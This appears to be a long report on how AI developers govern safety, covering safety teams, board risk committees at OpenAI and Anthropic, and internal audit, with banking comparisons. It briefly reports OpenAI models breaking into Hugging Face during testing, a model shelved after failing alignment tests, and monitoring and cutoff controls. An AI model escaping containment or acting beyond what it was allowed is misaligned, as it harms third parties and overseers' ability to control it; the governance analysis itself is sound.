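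Many developers have promised to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such promises among the features these policies share. A company can make such a promise without giving its safety team the right to invoke it.

### After the release

Once a model is public, the team watches what people do with it. It can link accounts that belong to the same attacker, which an outside researcher would struggle to do. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, though it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

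Safety leaders at OpenAI have the final say on one matter, disputes over publishing safety incidents. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Withdrawing a model that already has paying customers is a much bigger decision, which executives will probably keep for themselves.

### Dependence on the people it may delay

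A safety team gets its budget, computing power and staff from executives whose launches it may delay. Its members also rely on managers who want to ship products for good reviews and promotions. Schuett reports a related criticism from banking, that risk specialists who work too closely with the people making profits can adopt their appetite for risk. A safety researcher may write a milder report without being ordered to, after seeing that colleagues who wrote harsh ones now work on something else.

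The best-known example is OpenAI's superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to be spent over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down requests for much less. The pledge had no public schedule, so outsiders could not have noticed in the first year that OpenAI was falling behind.

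A rule can protect computing power for safety work better than a promise to a team. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning that involves tools on its stronger models. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. This computing power is for detection, unlike the 20% promised to the superalignment team, which was for long-term research. But executives who want a training run must now provide computing power for its monitoring too, whereas in 2023 they had a strong incentive to take computing power from the superalignment team.

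### Reorganisations and cuts

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff many times since. Calcalist notes that it no longer has a mission alignment team or an AGI readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

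The Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, is a more disputed case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026 and had given responsibility for areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said, in a reply added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that research leaders for each area all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people now own different risks. Whether they still form a team is disputed, but that matters less than whether Jain can overrule a product manager.

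The sequence supports only limited conclusions. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The Preparedness team was there to make that kind of judgement. So the company could still restrain itself, but, as The Next Web points out, it did not say who made the decision.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, which The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises, he mainly blamed the company's culture rather than its organisation chart, saying that launches follow one another too quickly to leave room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account is one person's view, but few people have seen as many of these launches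 from the inside.

Large companies have cut ethics teams too, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work. Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers turn the company's AI principles into products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and that Microsoft then laid off the rest. Managers were under heavy pressure at the time to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but lost the people who had worked on applying them. At Twitter, Elon Musk cut nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, a week after buying the company, despite the team's public reputation. The team had published research on bias in Twitter's own systems, which few companies allow.

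### When a company goes around the gate

A safety team's power to stop a release also fails if someone else can release the model. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model there, but later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

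Microsoft had the model and the customers, so it could start the test without asking the joint board or overruling it. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. The board's formal power to block a release would have been more effective if Microsoft's engineers had been unable to switch the model on without a recorded approval. OpenAI's current control system for research works somewhat similarly. It cuts off models at the level of the shared infrastructure, whatever code an individual researcher has written.

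### What the staff report

Two studies interviewed people who do this kind of work, mostly on fairness and other social effects of AI. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many did the work on top of their official jobs, without it being clear who was accountable for the result, and their employers often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author, later led the Twitter team that Musk cut.

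For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and they could rarely express their results in the metrics managers used to judge success. They also lost time to reorganisations, because people without formal authority rely on knowing which engineer to ask and who owes them a favour, and each reorganisation makes some of that knowledge obsolete. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

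These samples are small, and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. The interviews also took place before most developers had safety frameworks, which give today's safety staff more formal standing than most of the interviewees had. Still, the complaint about launches closely matches Robinson's from 2026. The personal risk also appears to remain, given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons the two sides dispute.

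### The case for embedding specialists

Some of these reorganisations may have made products safer. The Next Web gives the argument for them, which is that a company can file warnings with a central risk team and forget them, and that the team's members work at a distance from the engineers who build the models. A biological weapons specialist who sits with the engineers can change the training data and see the effect the same day. A separate team would have written a report, which the engineers might have read only after the launch.

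The argument is strongest for building safeguards, which requires people who know the systems in detail. An outside committee could have recommended isolating training runs from the internet, monitoring a model's internal activity and cutting off its output within seconds, but it could not have built these safeguards.

Embedding is much weaker for judging whether the safeguards are good enough. An embedded specialist who thinks a model is too dangerous has to tell the manager who assigns their work and has probably committed to a launch date. Microsoft's case also suggests that embedding can be a step toward cutting a team, since the company moved most of its ethics and society team into other groups a few months before it laid off the rest. A sensible company would embed the people who build safeguards and keep a smaller, separate group to judge them, with enough technical skill that the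 builders could not dismiss its judgments.

### Telling real influence from a title

A few facts show whether a safety team has influence, and a director, an auditor or a job applicant could ask about most of them.

A safety team's power to stop a release depends first on whom its head reports to. If the head of safety reports to the head of research or product, the person who wants to ship decides any disagreement between them. A direct route to the chief executive helps, and a route to the directors helps more, provided the head of safety has used it at least once. Job titles are a poor guide, since a "vice-president of research and safety" could slow research for safety's sake or put research ahead of safety.

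A company that reserves resources for a safety team should state the amount and the deadline. OpenAI's commitment to its superalignment team, "20% over four years", included both, but outsiders could not have checked it until 2027. If OpenAI had published how much computing power the team requested and received each quarter, they would have seen the problem within months.

Written rules on the power to stop work should specify who can stop what, for how long, and who can restart it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does fairly well because it names the teams and sets a deadline, but it covers only activity that the monitors flag. Under the company's published rules for releases, safety leaders make recommendations and executives decide. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, so a recommendation can carry great weight when executives are willing to listen.

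The most revealing evidence would be a record of each time an executive overruled the safety team, including the team's recommendation, the executive's decision and the reasons. A company could give the full record to its directors and publish a yearly count. The count would need careful interpretation, because a team that is never overruled may be very persuasive or may have learned to recommend only what executives already want. The directors could tell which by comparing a few recommendations with the test results.

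## Board risk committees: what directors can see and decide

Companies set up board risk committees to help directors understand the risks they can make decisions about. A few directors spend more time on risk than the full board could, and then report back to it.

### The charter and the calendar

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company and lets it delegate some of its authority to a committee of directors. Depending on its charter, the committee may only be able to review risks and make recommendations, or it may be able to delay a release on its own. Even a committee that can only advise reports to the full board, which can dismiss the chief executive.

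Regulators set much of the charter for risk committees at American banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required larger listed banks to set up these committees. Under a 2014 Federal Reserve rule, the committee of a bank with at least $50 billion in assets needed an independent chair and at least one member with experience managing risk at a large firm. It had to meet at least quarterly, keep full records and hear from the chief risk officer, who reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

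Quarterly meetings are better suited to overseeing a bank's loans than AI models. Frontier developers make a major release about once a quarter, so a quarterly committee meets about once per release, but not necessarily in the week when a decision is needed. In the hospital example, the committee would need a special meeting between Tuesday and Friday. If only the chair or the chief executive can call that meeting, the head of the safety team has to persuade one of them first.

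### What reaches the directors

Executives usually draft the agenda and write the papers. Committee members read the papers in the days before the meeting and question the executives for an hour or two. The chair then summarises the discussion for the other directors. A safety team might know that two of its nine tests gave strange results, but the committee's paper might call these "minor caveats" and the chair might leave them out of the summary. The other directors would then believe that the model had passed, even though nobody had lied to them.

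Delaware law generally protects directors who relied in good faith on reports from officers or experts, even if the reports were wrong, so directors can be fairly comfortable depending on executives for information. A committee that wants more information can meet staff without their managers, read internal audit's reports or hire its own experts. US law gives the audit committee of a listed company the right to hire advisers at the company's expense, but a risk committee needs its charter to grant that right.

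OpenAI's former directors complained of this problem. Helen Toner, one of those who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness, asked to assume that this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. That is an opinion about an allegation, but a risk committee should still ask how its members would find out about such conduct.

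### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors who never ask about serious problems can, in principle, be liable. A Delaware court set out the duty of oversight in the 1996 *Caremark* case, and later rulings gave it two parts. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its reports. A shareholder who sues has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most such cases fail early.

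In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. A lower court had dismissed the claim, partly because Blue Bell had food safety managers and government inspectors visited its plants. The Supreme Court disagreed because the question was what the directors themselves had done. According to the complaint, they had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must report problems to them. The complaint also alleged that managers had received worrying inspection results, but the minutes of the directors' meetings recorded only good news. The court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company. It did not decide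 whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled.

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over allegations that they had given no committee responsibility for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

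A developer that sells little except AI models looks a lot like Blue Bell, so a court could easily treat the safety of those models as mission critical. Its directors would then need to put safety on the agenda regularly, require reports and respond to alarming ones. The duty requires little else, and directors could meet it without understanding the reports or making a sensible decision about them.

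The SolarWinds case shows how little oversight the law requires of directors. In 2020 hackers used the company's software to get into US government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the responsible committees had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery criticised this but dismissed the case, because a poor reporting system is not the same as bad faith and the directors had not let the company break the law. Laws that require developers to follow their own safety frameworks could make a similar claim about AI easier to bring. But even a successful claim normally compensates the company rather than the people its product harmed.

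A committee that would satisfy a court may not keep the product safe. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of directors in August 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The committee may well have prevented other failures, but nobody can count those.

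### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had stronger legal powers than Boeing's and answered to fewer owners. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they owed their duty to its mission, so investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

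The directors still had their legal power and could have refused to give in, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive a collapse. Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board as part of the settlement.

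OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was a bad test of whether directors can stop a dangerous model. The board was dismissing a popular chief executive and gave hardly any reasons in public. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety. A committee that delays one release by a month, and explains why, asks much less of staff and investors. Still, the employees who would have to accept the delay often own shares whose value depends on launches.

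The directors' defeat also affected OpenAI's governance rules. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's later effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee whose first four members included its chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). So he was helping to oversee his own launches, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release.

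In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected, so OpenAI had to bargain with them. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it agreed to the following:

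- The committee belongs to the Foundation and not to the company. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's directors and their committees, and receives the information that they receive.
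- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's directors decide.

The second of these is unusually strong. If the head of product in the hospital example proved that the test was faulty and the model was under the limit, the committee could still hold the model back. The promises are also harder to drop than Axon's promise to consult its ethics board, because California can take a dispute to court and OpenAI must notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions. But the Foundation has these powers over the company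 only while it holds its special shares, and its own directors decide whether to keep those shares.

There is now some evidence that the Foundation has imposed its values on the business. Robert Weissman, a critic, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no such evidence. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises, quotes this testimony but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power. The length of the delays is also unknown, so it is impossible to say whether they cost OpenAI anything.

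The campaign's other complaints are mostly about the committee's capacity. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or said what counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could block a training run as well as a release. It is also not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

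Most of what the committee knows comes from the company. OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams. In November 2026 the committee gained a source outside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study in which its researchers examine OpenAI's alignment tests from the inside. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the committee gets the complete findings, and the researchers can take disputes about access directly to the committee.

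### Paul Christiano's appointment

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to approve the company's business plans in one role and check their safety in the other. OpenAI had promised to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and it appears to have kept that promise a few weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano.

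Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined both the committee and the OpenAI Foundation's board of directors, and he can observe the company's board meetings but not vote there. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says he will stay out of all matters there involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, so the government will not have his expertise on that work.

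The main strength of Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board is probably his concern about AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he asks people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. He can understand a test report without help and has little reason to approve it without scrutiny. However, he has only one vote on the committee, which does not publish its votes.

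### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust operates one level above the board. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect directors but don't rule on models. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but nothing in that legal form makes them answer to the public if they don't. Directors who owe their seats to the Trust have at least one reason to consider the public interest.

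Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to choose directors. Under the original plan, the Trust chose one of five directors, would eventually choose three, and would receive advance notice of certain major decisions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By April 2026, Anthropic had announced that the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board. By October, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, leaving the board evenly split between three Trust appointees and three other directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that the chief executive could break a tie.

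Anthropic rewrote its voting rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the new rules. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to choose three of the seven directors. The Trust chooses the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. The trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit and pick their own successors, which protects them from the displeasure of the founders and nearly everyone else.

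A trustee who heard about the hospital test on Tuesday could do little by Friday except call the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or in setting strategy. OpenAI's committee is much better suited to stopping one model. Over several years the Trust could matter more, because the directors it picks can replace the chief executive and influence every later model. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, so they have no duty to put safety above everything else. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety.

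It is uncertain whether the Trust could win a fight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the preliminary prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and describes it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the agreement behind such a trust could easily leave it weak unintentionally, and cited OpenAI as proof that real power may differ from formal power. The comparison with OpenAI holds only partly, because replacing a director attracts less attention than dismissing a chief executive, and staff are less likely to threaten to resign over it. But if the new directors then turned against the founders, they would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

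### A committee with many other subjects

Large listed companies tend to assign AI to an existing board committee. Microsoft said in 2024 that its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee provided oversight and guidance on responsible AI. That committee also covered the environment and other public policy questions, while the audit committee handled cybersecurity. This division is reasonable for a company that sells much besides AI, though it leaves little time for each subject at each meeting. Such a committee can ask whether the company has a sound process for releasing models, but it is unlikely to discover that a particular test was faulty.

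### What happened at the banks

AI companies are too few, and their board risk committees too new, for anyone to measure whether the committees reduce risk. The best substitute is evidence from banks' risk committees.

The most encouraging study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013). They scored just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors' risk committee met more often than average and had an independent member with banking experience. They measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, by a bank's average share return on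 its worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a high score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next.

This design cannot prove that the risk officers and committees made the difference, because strong risk functions were not randomly assigned to banks. A cautious chief executive might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have been safer even with a weak risk officer. Measuring the score a year early does not solve this, since the caution could have come even earlier. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer, so even if the effect is real, much of it may come from that officer rather than the committee. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance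 in the Financial Crisis*, a 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, also suggests that the chief risk officer's role matters. Banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors rather than the chief executive, while more conventional measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test, because it forced risk committees on banks that had not chosen them. It required listed banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a committee, and the rules under it also required those above $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues, compared changes in risk at the banks that had to adopt these functions with changes at other banks.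 It also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, which should differ little except in what the law required of them. Neither comparison showed that a committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk.

The null result has limits because the banks on either side of the $10 billion line differed in more than their committees. Other rules, including stress tests, also started at that size. But those rules should mostly have made the larger banks safer, so the lack of any reduction in risk is more striking. A bank that sets up a committee because it must may also appoint agreeable members and give them little to do. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a committee can perhaps help a company that wants strong risk control, but a company can also have one without wanting that control.

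Frequent meetings are not a reliable sign of good oversight either. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, which would have counted in the bank's favour on Ellul and Yerramilli's score. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months that year and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks.

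René Stulz and colleagues give a different explanation in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021). They too found that setting up a committee did not lower a bank's risk on average, and they argue that there was no reason to expect it to. Banks make money by taking risks, and a good committee helps directors take the amount that suits the bank, which is sometimes more than before. As this theory predicts, many large banks set up risk committees before the law required them.

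If that is right, copying bank risk committees for AI has a serious problem. The level of risk that suits a developer's shareholders can be far too high for everyone else, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a model that helps someone attack hospitals harms people who own no shares. A committee that serves the company's appetite for risk well would still approve too many releases. OpenAI's rule that its directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety directly addresses this problem, but no bank in these studies had a similar rule, so the banking evidence cannot show whether it works.

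## Internal audit: checking whether the controls work

Directors who suspect that an executive's paper leaves something out can ask the executive about it or send internal auditors to check. The auditors test whether the safety team, the managers and the written rules do what the company says they do. An audit might reveal that a test of a model's ability to hack hospitals was run on an older version of the model, or that the result never reached the person who approved the release. Making the model less capable of such hacking is the safety team's job.

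### One audit from start to finish

Internal auditors usually try to spend their time where the most risk remains after the company has applied its controls. Gomez and colleagues describe how this would work at a frontier developer. Suppose the developer has a rule, like the one OpenAI had by November 2026, that no model enters internal use before a safety review, and the directors want to know whether staff follow it.

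The auditors begin by reading the company's strategy papers, directors' papers, safety framework and regulatory filings to learn what it has promised. They then list the company's risks and score each one, typically by likelihood and impact. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, a catastrophic cyberattack by criminals using a model scores 15, a test that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. With a score of 8, the internal-use rule could wait two or three years for an audit, as low-risk areas commonly do. The example also leaves out models that do damage by themselves during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. A real list can have the same gap, and auditors who work from it will then check the wrong things.

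Next, the auditors list everything they could examine, which they call the audit universe. They trace how each harm could happen and mark every point where a control should stop it. For a dangerous model in internal use, those points include the safety test, the approval decision, the system that gives employees access and the monitoring afterwards. Some controls address several risks. An incident response team, for example, is needed for almost every risk on the list.

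The head of internal audit turns this into a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the directors or their risk committee approve it. In the sample plan, auditing the company's hacking tests takes 100 days and auditing its incident response takes 80. The directors' approval partly protects the auditors, because an executive who wants to keep them away from the internal-use rule has to explain why to the directors.

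During fieldwork, the auditors first check whether the rule would work if everyone followed it, then whether everyone does. The wording may leave gaps. For example, "internal use" might not cover a researcher who lets 20 colleagues try a model for a week, or the rule might allow urgent exceptions without naming anyone who must approve them.

To find out what people did, the auditors should start from the access logs rather than the file of completed reviews, which omits any model that nobody reviewed. Suppose the logs show that employees used 11 new models last year. Nine were reviewed first, one was reviewed four days late, and one was never reviewed because its engineers considered it a minor update. The auditors would interview those engineers. They could also compare digital fingerprints of the model files to confirm that employees used the version the safety team tested, and search the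 minutes for unresolved objections.

The report gives each finding a risk rating, an explanation of why it matters, a recommendation, management's response and the name of the person responsible for fixing it. Here the auditors might recommend that the access system block any model without a recorded approval from being switched on. The report goes to both management and the directors. Some months later the auditors check for evidence of the fix, perhaps by trying to switch on a harmless test model without approval, and they keep the finding open if the model starts.

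The audit would not have stopped the unreviewed model, which employees may have been using for months by then. A company can shorten the delay by ordering an unscheduled audit, and Gomez and colleagues list a missing safety sign-off as one reason to do so. An unscheduled audit takes six to eight weeks and supports a weaker conclusion than a full audit.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that some flaws in a developer's risk management will probably go unnoticed unless someone has the job of looking for them. Much of the argument concerns the tests that safety teams run. A developer may never test for a certain capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what other companies test for. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world, so auditors could try to predict later results from early ones,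 which would help managers judge how far to trust the tests. The people who build a model often also test it during training, and they want to finish it. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem too generous.

Schuett also suggests that technically skilled auditors could test whether a model can deceive its testers. This would be useful, but it suits a safety team better, because auditors should not have to judge tests they designed.

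Safety frameworks' promises to pause development are an obvious subject for an audit. A pause would be very expensive, so the staff who decide whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to conclude that they are. They may complete every step the framework requires without asking whether the model is safe.

Internal audit would also give directors information that has not passed through the executives. Schuett cites the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a warning of what can happen when directors do not trust what management tells them, but concedes that it is hard to know what internal auditors would have changed. Auditors could have checked whether a particular model had its safety review, but they had no way to make 700 employees accept the directors' decision.

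Finally, internal auditors, like an ethics board, could take a whistleblower's concerns to the directors. Because the auditors work for the company, whistleblowers would not have to send sensitive details outside it, as they might with an external ethics board. Internal auditors don't typically do this, and they would need to be good at keeping a source's name secret.

There is some evidence from other industries that internal audit helps. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But these findings are mostly associations, so they have the same weakness as the research on banks' risk officers.

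### Friction, capture and a shortage of auditors

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and repeating the work could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Schuett argues that a delay can still be in the developer's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because investors were reacting to an embarrassing demonstration and might well have rewarded a rushed release that went smoothly. A two-month delay is more than half the usual gap between major releases, so executives have plenty of reason to resist.

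Another danger is capture, when auditors come to serve the managers they are supposed to check. Reporting directly to the board helps, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. They can answer requests slowly, praise the auditors who cause the least trouble, or offer them better jobs elsewhere in the company. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside checks, including external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards.

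The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad control. An auditor who cannot understand a test report has to ask the safety team what it means, which leaves the directors relying on the safety team's assessment of its own work. Few people know both AI and internal audit, a profession that has traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. In 2024 there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer, and any method might quickly become outdated.

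### Choosing what to audit

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function: what it covers, who does the audits, how often they do them and what they may see. On coverage, they compare audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance.

An audit of the model checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do and whether its filters withstand determined attackers. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive because it requires scarce specialists and secure access, and it can delay a release while the team repeats its tests. The findings quickly become outdated because people keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards.

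An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Gomez and colleagues rate its cost, its disruption and how quickly its findings become outdated as medium. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills. They can find out whether the company would notice an attacker getting past the safeguards, but not how often attackers succeed.

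A governance audit examines who makes decisions, whether concerns get escalated and whether directors receive the information they need. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, so it is cheap and barely disrupts engineers. Its findings stay accurate longer than those of other kinds of audit because companies seldom change who has authority over what. But it can miss serious technical failures. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident procedures but still failed to patch known weaknesses, which hackers then exploited.

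These ratings are judgements and nobody has measured them at a frontier developer, but they suggest that a company wanting to show it has internal audit could be tempted to choose governance audits, which are the cheapest and least disruptive and need repeating least often. These would confirm that someone signed the safety review for a new model, but not whether the tests behind it were any good. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three levels gives the most durable findings, at a high total cost. The company could limit the disruption by scheduling the parts around its releases.

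### Staff, timing and access

A company can employ its own auditors, outsource all the work to a firm, or combine the two. Employees know how the company works and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Auditors who come from the safety team need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped to design. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive information with it, and the firm may hope to sell consultancy to the same client.

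Gomez and colleagues favour having an in-house head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists. A company can also change its arrangements as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. That suits governance and stable systems, but findings about a frontier model can be out of date within months. More frequent audits require safety staff to find documents and sit through interviews instead of testing models. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. They recommend updating the audit plan several times a year, which is much less of a burden because it mainly takes up the time of the head of internal audit.

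Some checks can run all the time. For the internal-use rule, a program could compare the access logs with the list of approved models every hour and alert the auditors to any mismatch. It would catch the unreviewed model on its first day, and engineers would have to answer questions only if something was wrong. The program could not tell a careful review from a careless one, and somebody would still have to check that it works.

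The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. To judge whether a control works, they need interviews, incident records and often technical material, as well as policies and procedures. Some of the technical material would be very dangerous if stolen. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the company's safeguards.

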